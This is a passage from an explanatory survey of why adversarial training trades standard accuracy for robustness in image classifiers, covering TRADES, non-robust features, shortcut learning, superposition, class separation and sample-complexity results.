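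Ordinary adversarial training instead scores the altered input against the true label, so its single loss mixes both kinds of error. Because the second term in TRADES does not use the true label, unlabelled data can help estimate it.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with ten values of $\beta$ on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They allowed each pixel to change by up to about 8 steps out of 255 in the photographs and by up to 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1 in the digits. The table shows three of the settings.

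| Weight $\beta$ | Photographs: standard accuracy | Photographs: accuracy under attack | Digits: standard accuracy | Digits: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

For the photographs, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered standard accuracy by 4.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by about 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 6. For the digits, raising $\beta$ over the whole range lowered standard accuracy by a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues say this is probably because the task is easier. Accuracy under attack was measured with a search of 20 steps on the photographs and 40 on the digits, so these figures are upper bounds on accuracy against the strongest possible attack.

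These figures from 2019 show the choices open to one training method with particular networks and datasets, but not where the limit comes from. The identity for robust error holds for any classifier, even one with no boundary error, and the general bound holds for any two-class distribution, even one that allows perfect accuracy and perfect robustness together. So only the striped example in Zhang and colleagues' work proves that data can force a tradeoff.

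### How far the decision boundary moves

Two papers from October 2026 give more precise accounts of what is lost in robust training. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, study two-class problems in which the classifier may label any region of space positive. They measure how far apart the positive regions of the Bayes-optimal classifier and the best adversarially trained classifier are at the worst point within a bounded part of the space. If the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, this distance is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. If the boundary may have corners, it is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Their examples show that neither rate can be improved in general.

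A one-dimensional case shows why the boundary moves at all. Suppose that 80 per cent of inputs belong to a common class, with a bell curve centred at $-1$, and 20 per cent to a rare class, with a bell curve centred at $+1$, both with variance 1. The best ordinary classifier puts its threshold where the two weighted curves cross, at 0.693. An attacker with limit $\varepsilon$ can push rare inputs down across the threshold and common inputs up across it. The best threshold $t$ is then the one at which the rare curve at $t+\varepsilon$ is as high as the common curve at $t-\varepsilon$, which gives

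$$t = \frac{0.693}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the threshold moves to 0.770. If the two classes were equally common, it would stay at zero for any $\varepsilon$ below 1.

Morris and colleagues bound a distance, which still has to be converted into a loss of accuracy. Near the Bayes-optimal boundary the two classes are nearly equally likely, so putting an input on the wrong side adds little error. The loss of accuracy therefore grows roughly with the square of the distance. In the example, shifting the threshold by 0.077 raises the standard error only from 11.21 to 11.25 per cent. For smooth problems and small perturbations, then, the data do force a tradeoff, but it can be tiny.

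Morris and colleagues contrast their result with that of Tsipras and colleagues, which they describe as a result about linear classifiers, and suggest that more flexible classifiers escape the conflict. But the bound above covers every classifier, so a richer family of models would not help in that example. The results differ because of the distributions: Morris and colleagues assume that the probability density varies continuously, whereas the first feature in the model of Tsipras and colleagues takes only two values.

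The size of the perturbation matters too. In the example with 10,000 weak features, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.06 is small for each feature, but it is enough to move the centre of one class's weak features exactly onto the other's. A bound that shrinks with $\varepsilon$ can still allow a large loss at a fixed $\varepsilon$ if its constant is large, and for smooth boundaries the constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The bound is still much better than an earlier one by Morris and Murray, which shrank only as $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, that expression is about 0.999, so the earlier bound guarantees almost nothing.

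Morris and colleagues extend their theorem to finite data, but the number of examples it requires grows as $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$, where $d$ is the dimension and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. With only ten dimensions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 2$, that is about $10^{20}$ examples, up to a constant factor. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in principle but does not predict what a network will learn from the available photographs.

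### When robust training costs a transformer accuracy

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, identifies exactly when the loss occurs in one family of problems. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can learn in context, which means they use labelled examples in their input to label a new case without changing their parameters. Kumano studies a simplified, linear transformer that receives unaltered examples and then an altered case to classify. Each task has two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each label, centred on opposite sides of the origin. The attacker may move the new case by a limited total distance, less than the distance from the origin to either centre.

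The best weights explain the tradeoff. Suppose that the features vary independently, and that feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ (times the label) and variance $\lambda_i$. Without an attacker, the best linear classifier gives it the weight $\mu_i/\lambda_i$, so a weak feature with little noise can count for a great deal. With an attacker, the best weight is

$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau},$$

where $\tau$ is a number that grows with the attacker's limit. If all the features that carry any signal have the same variance, adding $\tau$ shrinks their weights by the same factor. The predictions then stay the same, and robustness costs no accuracy. If the variances differ, the proportions change and accuracy falls. Kumano defines $r$ as the number of distinct variances among the directions that carry signal. He proves that, with a deep enough model and unlimited tasks and examples, adversarial training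 lowers standard accuracy exactly when $\varepsilon > 0$ and $r \geq 2$.

The loss can be large even with two features. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and the other has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The ordinary classifier weights them in the ratio 1 to 20. If an attacker can move an input by a distance of 0.54, $\tau$ is about 1 and the best weights are 0.50 and 0.20.

| Weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
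|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker (1 and 20) | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Best with an attacker (0.50 and 0.20) | 86.0% | 69.2% |

The ordinary classifier relies on the feature with the smaller mean because that feature has very little noise under the expected conditions. The attacker can change the feature by more than this noise would, and can easily push it past zero. This resembles the designed forest, which has few firebreaks where sparks rarely land, although Kumano does not draw the comparison and the classifier here has no fixed resource to divide.

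Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on two-way classification tasks from image datasets, and tested them on classes that did not appear in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6 to 52.8 per cent and lowered standard accuracy from 77.4 to 67.0. On Caltech-256, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8 to 62.4 per cent and lowered standard accuracy from 78.0 to 74.6. Standard accuracy on Caltech-256 had a standard deviation of nearly 4 points across the five runs, so the 3.4-point loss is weak evidence of a tradeoff.

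### Constructed distributions

The main weakness of this position is that its proofs concern invented distributions. The stripe example works only if the stripes are as narrow as the attacker's reach. The model of Tsipras and colleagues needs a reliable feature that is sometimes wrong and many weak features that an attacker can reverse. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so nobody can determine $p$ for them, and critics reply that real image classes lie much further apart than $\varepsilon$. Kumano's theorem covers only bell-shaped distributions that share one mean and covariance up to rotation, and he leaves other data to future work.

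Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that a tension between the two goals "may exist", and that their model implicitly rules out a classifier whose standard and robust accuracy both exceed 99 per cent. To test whether real data behave similarly, they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. On the training images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from about 14 to 76 per cent and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98 to 94 per cent. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also gave a robust classifier, and adding less correlated pixels increased standard accuracy but reduced robustness.

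"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" also varied the number of images used to train deep networks. With few images, adversarial training improved standard accuracy on handwritten digits, because it worked like extra data. With more images, the benefit disappeared and standard accuracy fell below that of ordinary training. If the tradeoff came only from a shortage of data, the gap should have narrowed as the training set grew. However, the experiment stopped at the size of existing datasets, and robust learning may need far more data.

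People are the usual counterexample, since they recognize objects accurately and barely notice adversarial perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because models use brittle patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for a benchmark, the best current models may still rely on such patterns, and robust training would then lower their accuracy by stopping them from doing so. That loss would come from what the models learn, not from a tradeoff forced by the data.

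## The case that models learn predictive but unreliable features

Empirical risk minimization favours any input pattern that lowers the training loss, even an unreliable one. The loss does not measure why a pattern correlates with a label, or whether the correlation will hold on images from another camera or images altered by an attacker. Many researchers attribute the fragility of classifiers to this gap in the objective.

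Unreliable features are of two kinds. A non-robust feature predicts the label, but a small allowed perturbation can reverse that relationship. A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but not under changed conditions. For example, grass predicts "cow" if most cows in the training images are in fields, but not if the cows are somewhere else.

### What lowers the loss

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels of $+1$ and $-1$, they measure how well the feature predicts the label, first on unaltered inputs and then after an attacker has done the most harm possible within the perturbation set:

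$$\rho = \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big], \qquad \gamma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' \in S(x)} y\,f(x')\Big].$$

A useful but non-robust feature has a positive $\rho$ and a negative $\gamma$. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, each weak feature has a $\rho$ of about 0.03 and, against an attacker who can shift it by 0.06, a $\gamma$ of about $-0.03$. The one reliable feature has a $\rho$ of 0.90 and a $\gamma$ of 0.84.

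Suppose a classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of features, and its loss is the negative average of the label times that sum. If the two labels are equally common, the loss is $-\sum_f w_f\,\rho_f$, where $w_f$ is the weight on feature $f$. The loss does not depend on $\gamma$, so extra weight on a useful feature lowers it by the same amount whether or not an attacker can reverse that feature.

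Tsipras and colleagues built a synthetic data distribution that contained such features. Ilyas and colleagues claim that ordinary photographs also contain them and that standard networks depend on them.

### Learning from wrong labels

Their main experiment trains a network on images that look mislabelled. It has four steps:

1. Train a standard network, a ResNet-50, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which fall into ten classes.
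2. Pick a target class for each training image and alter the image in 100 small steps so that the network assigns it to that class. The total change (the square root of the summed squared changes) stays within 0.5 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that is about 2 steps out of 255 per value.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
4. Train a new network on the altered images and wrong labels, then test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

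Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. Some were random, so the visible object had almost no relation to the new label. Others were always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects, with changes of up to 3.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
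|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The next-class version is the harder test because the visible objects predict the shifted training labels. A network could fit the training set by learning that cat shapes mean "deer", and it would then mislabel every normal cat. The new network instead gave the correct label to 43.7 per cent of the normal test images and the shifted label to only 16.2 per cent. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real deer and help to identify them.

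As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the altered images with an adversarially trained network. The new network's test accuracy fell to 25.2 per cent with random targets and 5.8 per cent with next-class targets. In the next-class case, it had learned to associate shapes with the wrong labels, and it gave the shifted label to 65.5 per cent of test images.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the perturbations in the random-target version might carry faint traces of ordinary, robust patterns. He found that these traces explain at least 23.5 points of the 88 per cent accuracy. The objection is weaker against the next-class version, where robust patterns point to the wrong label and so should lower test accuracy.

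The experiment also suggests why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others trained separately. If the fragile patterns are in the data, different networks will learn similar ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images and found that the first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned the most from those images.

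### Removing the fragile patterns

If fragile patterns in the training data make networks fragile, ordinary training on data without those patterns should produce a robust network. To build such data, Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and recorded the activations of its last hidden layer for each training image. They then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave the result the training image's label. The new images should contain mainly the patterns that the robust network uses. For comparison, they built a second dataset in the same way, using a standard network.

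| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, changes up to 0.25 | Robust accuracy, changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The networks in the first three rows all had ordinary training, so their differences in robustness come from the data. However, ordinary training on the rebuilt images gives only part of the robustness that adversarial training does. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Robust accuracy was 61.6 per cent after adversarial training and 2.0 per cent after ordinary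 training on the rebuilt images. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the rebuilt images. Nobody has yet removed the fragility by cleaning the data alone.

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out what adversarial training does when the two classes are bell-shaped clouds with the same spread. As in Kumano's problem, the ordinary classifier relies heavily on directions in which the data vary little, and an attacker whose limit is on plain distance can exploit this. For attackers below a certain limit, adversarial training acts as if the variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction were

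$$\sigma_r^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 + c + \sqrt{c\,\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\sigma^4},$$

where $c$ goes to zero as the attacker's limit does. With $c = 0.1$, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19 and a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.14. The robust classifier thus treats the quiet direction as about 14 times noisier than it is and relies on it much less.

### Texture and shape

Unreliable patterns can also be plainly visible. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether image classifiers recognize objects by shape, as people do, or by surface texture. The experiment, now mainly of historical interest, used four convolutional networks, which scan an image with the same small detectors everywhere. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

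The researchers made 1,280 pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat with elephant skin, using software that repaints one image with the texture of another. People saw a picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories, and the networks classified the same pictures. Many answers matched neither the shape nor the texture. Among those that matched one, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, AlexNet 42.9 per cent, GoogLeNet 31.2 per cent, ResNet-50 22.1 per cent and VGG-16 17.2 per cent.

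Texture was enough to do well on ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show most objects, included the correct label in its top five guesses for 70.0 per cent of test photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When they trained and tested the patch network on repainted photographs, its top-five accuracy was 10.0 per cent. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape in 81 per cent of cases where shape and texture conflicted, compared with 22 per cent after training on the original photographs.

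The network trained only on repainted images had a first-guess accuracy of 60.2 per cent on ordinary photographs, against 76.1 per cent for the standard network. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the ordinary one raised this to 76.7 per cent, so adding the repainted images did not reduce accuracy. The network trained only on repainted images did better than the standard one on almost every distortion tested, including noise and changes of contrast, but not on blurred images. The distortions were random rather than worst-case. The networks date from 2012 to 2015, so the percentages do not describe current models.

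### Several rules, one score

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped texture bias with many other failures under the name shortcut learning. Their smallest example is a set of images that each show a star or a moon. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position to give correct answers in training and on new images of the same type. A network with three fully connected layers learned to use position, and it did no better than guessing when the objects could appear anywhere.

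More test images from the same source would not have revealed this. The data alone did not determine which rule the network learned, since a convolutional network cannot take this shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets still contain shortcuts. They cite a classifier that labelled an empty green hillside as grazing sheep, and a pneumonia detector that recognized hospitals by a metal marker on the X-ray. They also describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling colours apart, until researchers discovered that the rats were smelling the paint.

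D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The models may differ only in the random seed used in training, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. An evaluator needs a stress test, such as images from a different camera, to tell them apart. In the star and moon example, the shape rule and the position rule both score 100 per cent on the ordinary test. When the shapes are placed at random, the shape rule still scores 100 per cent and the position rule about 50.

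### Why training picks the simple rule

When several rules fit the training data, gradient descent tends to find the simplest. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this on artificial data in which several input numbers each predict the label. In one dataset, a single cut along one of these numbers separates the two labels. Along each of the others, the labels alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs several cuts. Shah and colleagues trained networks on the data, then scrambled chosen input numbers to remove any relation to the label.

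They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 means guessing. Scrambling the simple number brought the AUC down to 0.5, and scrambling all the complex ones left it at 1.0. The networks therefore used none of the complex patterns, though each was predictive. The result was the same when the simplest pattern had five bands and the others seven, and when more complex patterns were added. It held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

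A classifier that ignores redundant evidence is easier to fool. Suppose an input has 100 numbers, each equal to the label, $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier that reads only the first number and one that adds up all 100 are both always right. An attacker can reach the first classifier's decision boundary by moving the input a distance of 1, but reaching the second's takes a distance of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, because the shortest path changes every number by 1. The second classifier is therefore more robust and equally accurate. The example leaves out simplicity bias, since all 100 patterns are equally simple and training would probably use them all.

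Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work on simplicity bias relied on partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply one and establish the bias for networks with a single hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, if one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

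### Fragility without a shortage

These findings describe a different cause of fragility from the one in Carlson and Doyle's forest. In the allocation model, the designer has too little of a resource, the best division is unique, and protecting one part exposes another. A network that learns the positions of stars and moons has no such shortage, because it could have learned their shapes and fitted the training data equally well.

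The allocation model can be changed to match. Suppose that a hazard does no damage once protection against it reaches a certain level, and that the designer has more than enough resource to reach that level for every known hazard. Many allocations then have an expected loss of zero, and the objective does not determine where the surplus goes. The system may have no protection against an unplanned hazard, even though the surplus could have covered it without raising the expected loss. If so, the remedy is to specify more of what the system should withstand, through extra data, another architecture or a different loss. This need not lower accuracy. The repainted ImageNet photographs fit this account.

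Non-robust features are real evidence about the label, so a model that gives them up may lose accuracy, as the adversarially trained network did when it scored 90.8 per cent instead of 95.3. This is close to optimized fragility, as in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. But Ilyas and colleagues construct a problem with two features in which ordinary training produces a fragile model that uses both, while adversarial training produces a model that ignores the fragile feature and is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. A model can therefore rely on a fragile pattern that it does not need for accuracy.

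### Adversarial examples that carry no feature

Some adversarial examples exploit no pattern in the data. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made them by searching for changes that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. He then trained a new network on these images with their target labels, as in the relabelling experiment, and it did not learn to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result. They claim only that useful non-robust features exist, and that models will remain vulnerable unless training discourages the use of these features.

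Crawford and colleagues reproduced both experiments and tested how stable the two kinds of adversarial example are. They allowed changes of up to 16 steps out of 255 per pixel value, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the images, as in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1 per cent of the time. Those made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9 per cent of the time, and 85.7 per cent went back to the correct label.

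To estimate how common each kind is, the researchers trained four more copies of each network from different random starts and measured how much an altered image changed the copies' average output. A small change means the attack found a blind spot in one network, which they call an adversarial bug. A sizeable share of the successful examples from weak attacks were bugs, while most of those from stronger attacks used features of the data. Adversarial training protected against both. On CIFAR-10, attackers needed changes of about 32 steps out of 255 to manipulate the features that an adversarially trained network uses.

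Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp line between the two kinds, and they assume in their measure that networks with different random starts learn similar boundaries. Bugs are a form of underspecification, because the training data allow networks with different blind spots and the random start determines which ones a network has.

### Networks that use too little of the input

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural network*, argue that a network is fragile because it bases its decision on a small part of the available evidence, so an attacker only has to change that part. They reject the idea that features in the data cause the fragility.

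Gao and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns $d$ random points in $d$ dimensions, each with its own label. The coordinates follow a bell curve with variance 1, so any two points are usually about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. They compare a classifier that picks the nearest point, which tolerates any change of up to half that distance, with a linear network whose output is exactly 1 for the correct label and 0 for all the others. To give 0 for every other point, the network's output for one label must ignore everything its point has in common with the rest. That leaves a single direction, along which the point has a length of only about 1, however large $d$ is.

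Both classifiers are right on every unaltered point. With $d = 3{,}072$, as for a CIFAR-10 image, the nearest-point classifier withstands changes of about 39, while the attack in the proof fools the network with a typical change of about 2. In general, the network's tolerance can be as little as $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the best possible. Gao and colleagues conclude that a so-called non-robust feature may be a fragment of a robust one, and that removing it from the data would then be a mistake.

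The argument depends heavily on requiring outputs of exactly 1 and 0. A linear network with offsets could also compute the nearest-point rule, which scores label $i$ by $x_i \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x_i\rVert^2$. Correct labels alone therefore allow either a robust or a fragile network, and requiring the exact outputs selects the fragile one. Gao and colleagues say that the predictions match experiments on trained networks, including ImageNet networks. They extend the argument to non-linear networks, but only for changes small enough that the network's response is nearly linear.

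### More features than dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, return to scarcity as part of the explanation. Researchers who study networks' internals often describe a feature as a direction in a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units can have at most 20 directions at right angles to each other. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can represent many more features by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. Because of the overlap, each active feature also slightly activates others, and the network learns negative offsets that cancel this interference when it is small.

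Gorton and Lewis study a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and then tries to reconstruct them. If the features' directions are spread evenly, two of them typically overlap by about 0.2. An ordinary input with two other features active at strength 1 disturbs a given feature by at most about 0.4, and an offset of $-0.5$ removes that disturbance. An attacker can change all 99 other features by 0.05 each, in whichever direction increases the disturbance. This moves the input a distance of only about 0.5, but the disturbances add up to about 1.0, which exceeds the offset. Moving the input the same distance by changing a single other feature would add only about 0.1.

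The toy-network experiments varied how often features were present, since rarer features lead to more superposition. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per unit, except for a dip where features settle into opposite pairs. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per unit and roughly halved the average interference, so reducing vulnerability also reduced superposition.

Gorton and Lewis's account resembles the allocation model more closely than the other feature accounts do, though they do not mention Carlson and Doyle. The scarce resource is the number of dimensions. Ordinary training keeps average interference low on expected inputs, but an attacker produces combinations of features that those inputs almost never contain. If superposition is the main cause of this vulnerability, they argue, a tradeoff is unavoidable, because a network without it represents fewer features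 and loses capacity. They also suggest that the perturbations in the relabelling experiment teach a new network because they combine many useful features that interfere with one another.

The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct. Nobody can yet count its features, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders were more accurate on more robust versions of ResNet18, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. A multi-step attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351. But Gorton and Lewis could not change the superposition in ResNet18 directly to test its effect on robustness, and adversarial training may have made the activations easier to rebuild for some other reason.

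## The case that accuracy and robustness need not conflict

If superposition causes most of the fragility, as Gorton and Lewis suggest, making a model robust will always reduce its accuracy somewhat. Other researchers argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on ordinary photographs, but that present training methods don't find one. They variously blame too little data, a poor choice among models that fit the data equally well, overly simple classifiers, or a badly chosen definition of robust error. If any of these explanations is right, tuning a model to its training data can make it fragile but doesn't have to.

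### Classes that lie far apart

In the constructed examples that force a tradeoff, the attacker can turn an input of one class into a typical input of another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked whether real images allow this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They call a distribution *r*-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. They measure distance as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 1, because $\varepsilon$ limits the same quantity. An attacker can turn two images with different labels into the same image only if they are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other.

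The table gives the smallest distances they found, leaving out a handful of noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

| Dataset | Usual $\varepsilon$ | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
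| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is more than twice the usual $\varepsilon$. Yang and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier exists for any separated distribution. Let $\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}_i)$ be the distance from an input $x$ to the nearest possible input of class $i$. The classifier picks the class with the smallest value of

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}_i)}{r}.$$

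An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than $r$, each distance changes by less than $r$, so its own class is still the nearest. With the CIFAR-10 figures, an altered image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from the others.

The function behind this classifier is also smooth. Its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it, is at most $1/r$, so wider separation allows a smoother function.

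### What the measured distances leave open

The theorem shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to learn it. Computing $f_i$ requires every possible image of each class, and a training set contains only some of them. Yang and colleagues point out that their classifier coincides with one that copies the label of the nearest training image only with unlimited data. They also acknowledge that the theorem concerns whole distributions, whereas they measured samples.

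Yang and colleagues repeated their measurements after giving the images random labels. On CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different labels were then 0.125 apart, which is still about four times $\varepsilon$. The average distance from a training image to the nearest one with another label was 0.476, compared with 0.479 for the true labels. Randomly labelled digits also stayed more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. A smooth, robust classifier therefore exists for these random labels too, but it could only guess the labels of new images. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a finite set of images can be far apart even if the labels are meaningless.

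Yang and colleagues say that the distribution used by Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable feature and many weak ones, is not separated. They are right about the whole distribution, because bell curves extend without limit, but a sample from it would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two random inputs almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one of them, and a short calculation shows that this would almost certainly hold for every pair with different labels in a sample of 50,000. The attacker in that example can move each feature by only 0.06, yet no classifier is both highly accurate and robust there. Separation in a sample therefore cannot rule out a forced tradeoff. Anyone arguing that a robust image classifier is possible must also assume that the images in a dataset represent the ones it lacks.

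To show that ordinary networks can be both accurate and robust, Yang and colleagues trained some on the test images as well as the training images. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network was 100 per cent accurate on unaltered test images and 99.99 per cent accurate under attack, so it had enough capacity to fit those images robustly. Adversarial training without the test images gave 83.5 per cent accuracy on unaltered test images and 43.5 per cent under attack. That network was about 93 per cent accurate under attack on its training images, so its main failure was in generalizing from training images to new ones.

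Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. On images of house numbers, dropout raised the standard accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent and its accuracy under attack from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7 per cent standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network stayed about nine points below ordinary training in standard accuracy. They conclude that the tradeoff comes from current methods. These experiments are consistent with that conclusion, but none of them removes the tradeoff.

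### Why robust learning needs more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a setting in which a shortage of data alone creates the gap between accuracy and robustness. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each input has $d$ features. Feature $j$ is normally distributed with mean $y\theta_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The learner doesn't know the values $\theta_j$. It multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average of the results as the weights of a linear classifier.

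With $d = 10{,}000$ features, means of $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma = 5$, a classifier trained on a single example has standard accuracy above 99.9 per cent. Its weights are mostly noise, but the errors in them largely cancel when it adds up all the features. An attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ lowers the margin by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, where the errors do not cancel, so accuracy under attack is close to zero. It rises to about 29 per cent with four training examples and above 99 per cent with ten.

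Schmidt and colleagues prove that the gap between the number of examples needed for standard accuracy and for robust accuracy grows with dimension. If $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$, one example is enough for 99 per cent standard accuracy, and a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ is enough for 99 per cent robust accuracy. When $\sigma$ is at the top of that range, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing under attack with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples.

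In their experiments with more than 600,000 training images of house numbers, standard accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did. This fits the allocation model if training examples are the scarce resource, because a set large enough for the expected inputs contains too little information to protect against altered ones. Unlike a fixed stock of firebreaks, a training set can grow until both accuracies are high.

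### How correct data can raise the error

A shortage of data can also explain why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy, an effect Schmidt's model does not address. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, study overparameterized models, which have more parameters than they need to fit the training data exactly. In their analysis, training picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the data.

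Their example has three inputs and an output that follows the rule $y = \theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2 + \theta_3x_3$ exactly. The inputs are uncorrelated, and $\lambda_i$ is the average square of input $i$. A model with weights $\hat\theta_i$ has the standard error

$$\lambda_1(\hat\theta_1-\theta_1)^2 + \lambda_2(\hat\theta_2-\theta_2)^2 + \lambda_3(\hat\theta_3-\theta_3)^2.$$

The only ordinary training input is $(0,0,1)$, which determines $\theta_3$. The data don't constrain the other two weights, so the smallest-norm solution sets them to zero, and the standard error is $\lambda_1\theta_1^2 + \lambda_2\theta_2^2$.

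Now add the input $(1,1,0)$ with its correct output, $\theta_1+\theta_2$. The smallest-norm solution splits this sum equally, so both weights become $(\theta_1+\theta_2)/2$. Each is then wrong by $(\theta_1-\theta_2)/2$ in size, and the standard error is $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2/4$. Subtract the old error from the new one, multiply by 4 and factor the result. If $\theta_1+\theta_2$ is positive, the extra point increases the error exactly when

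$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

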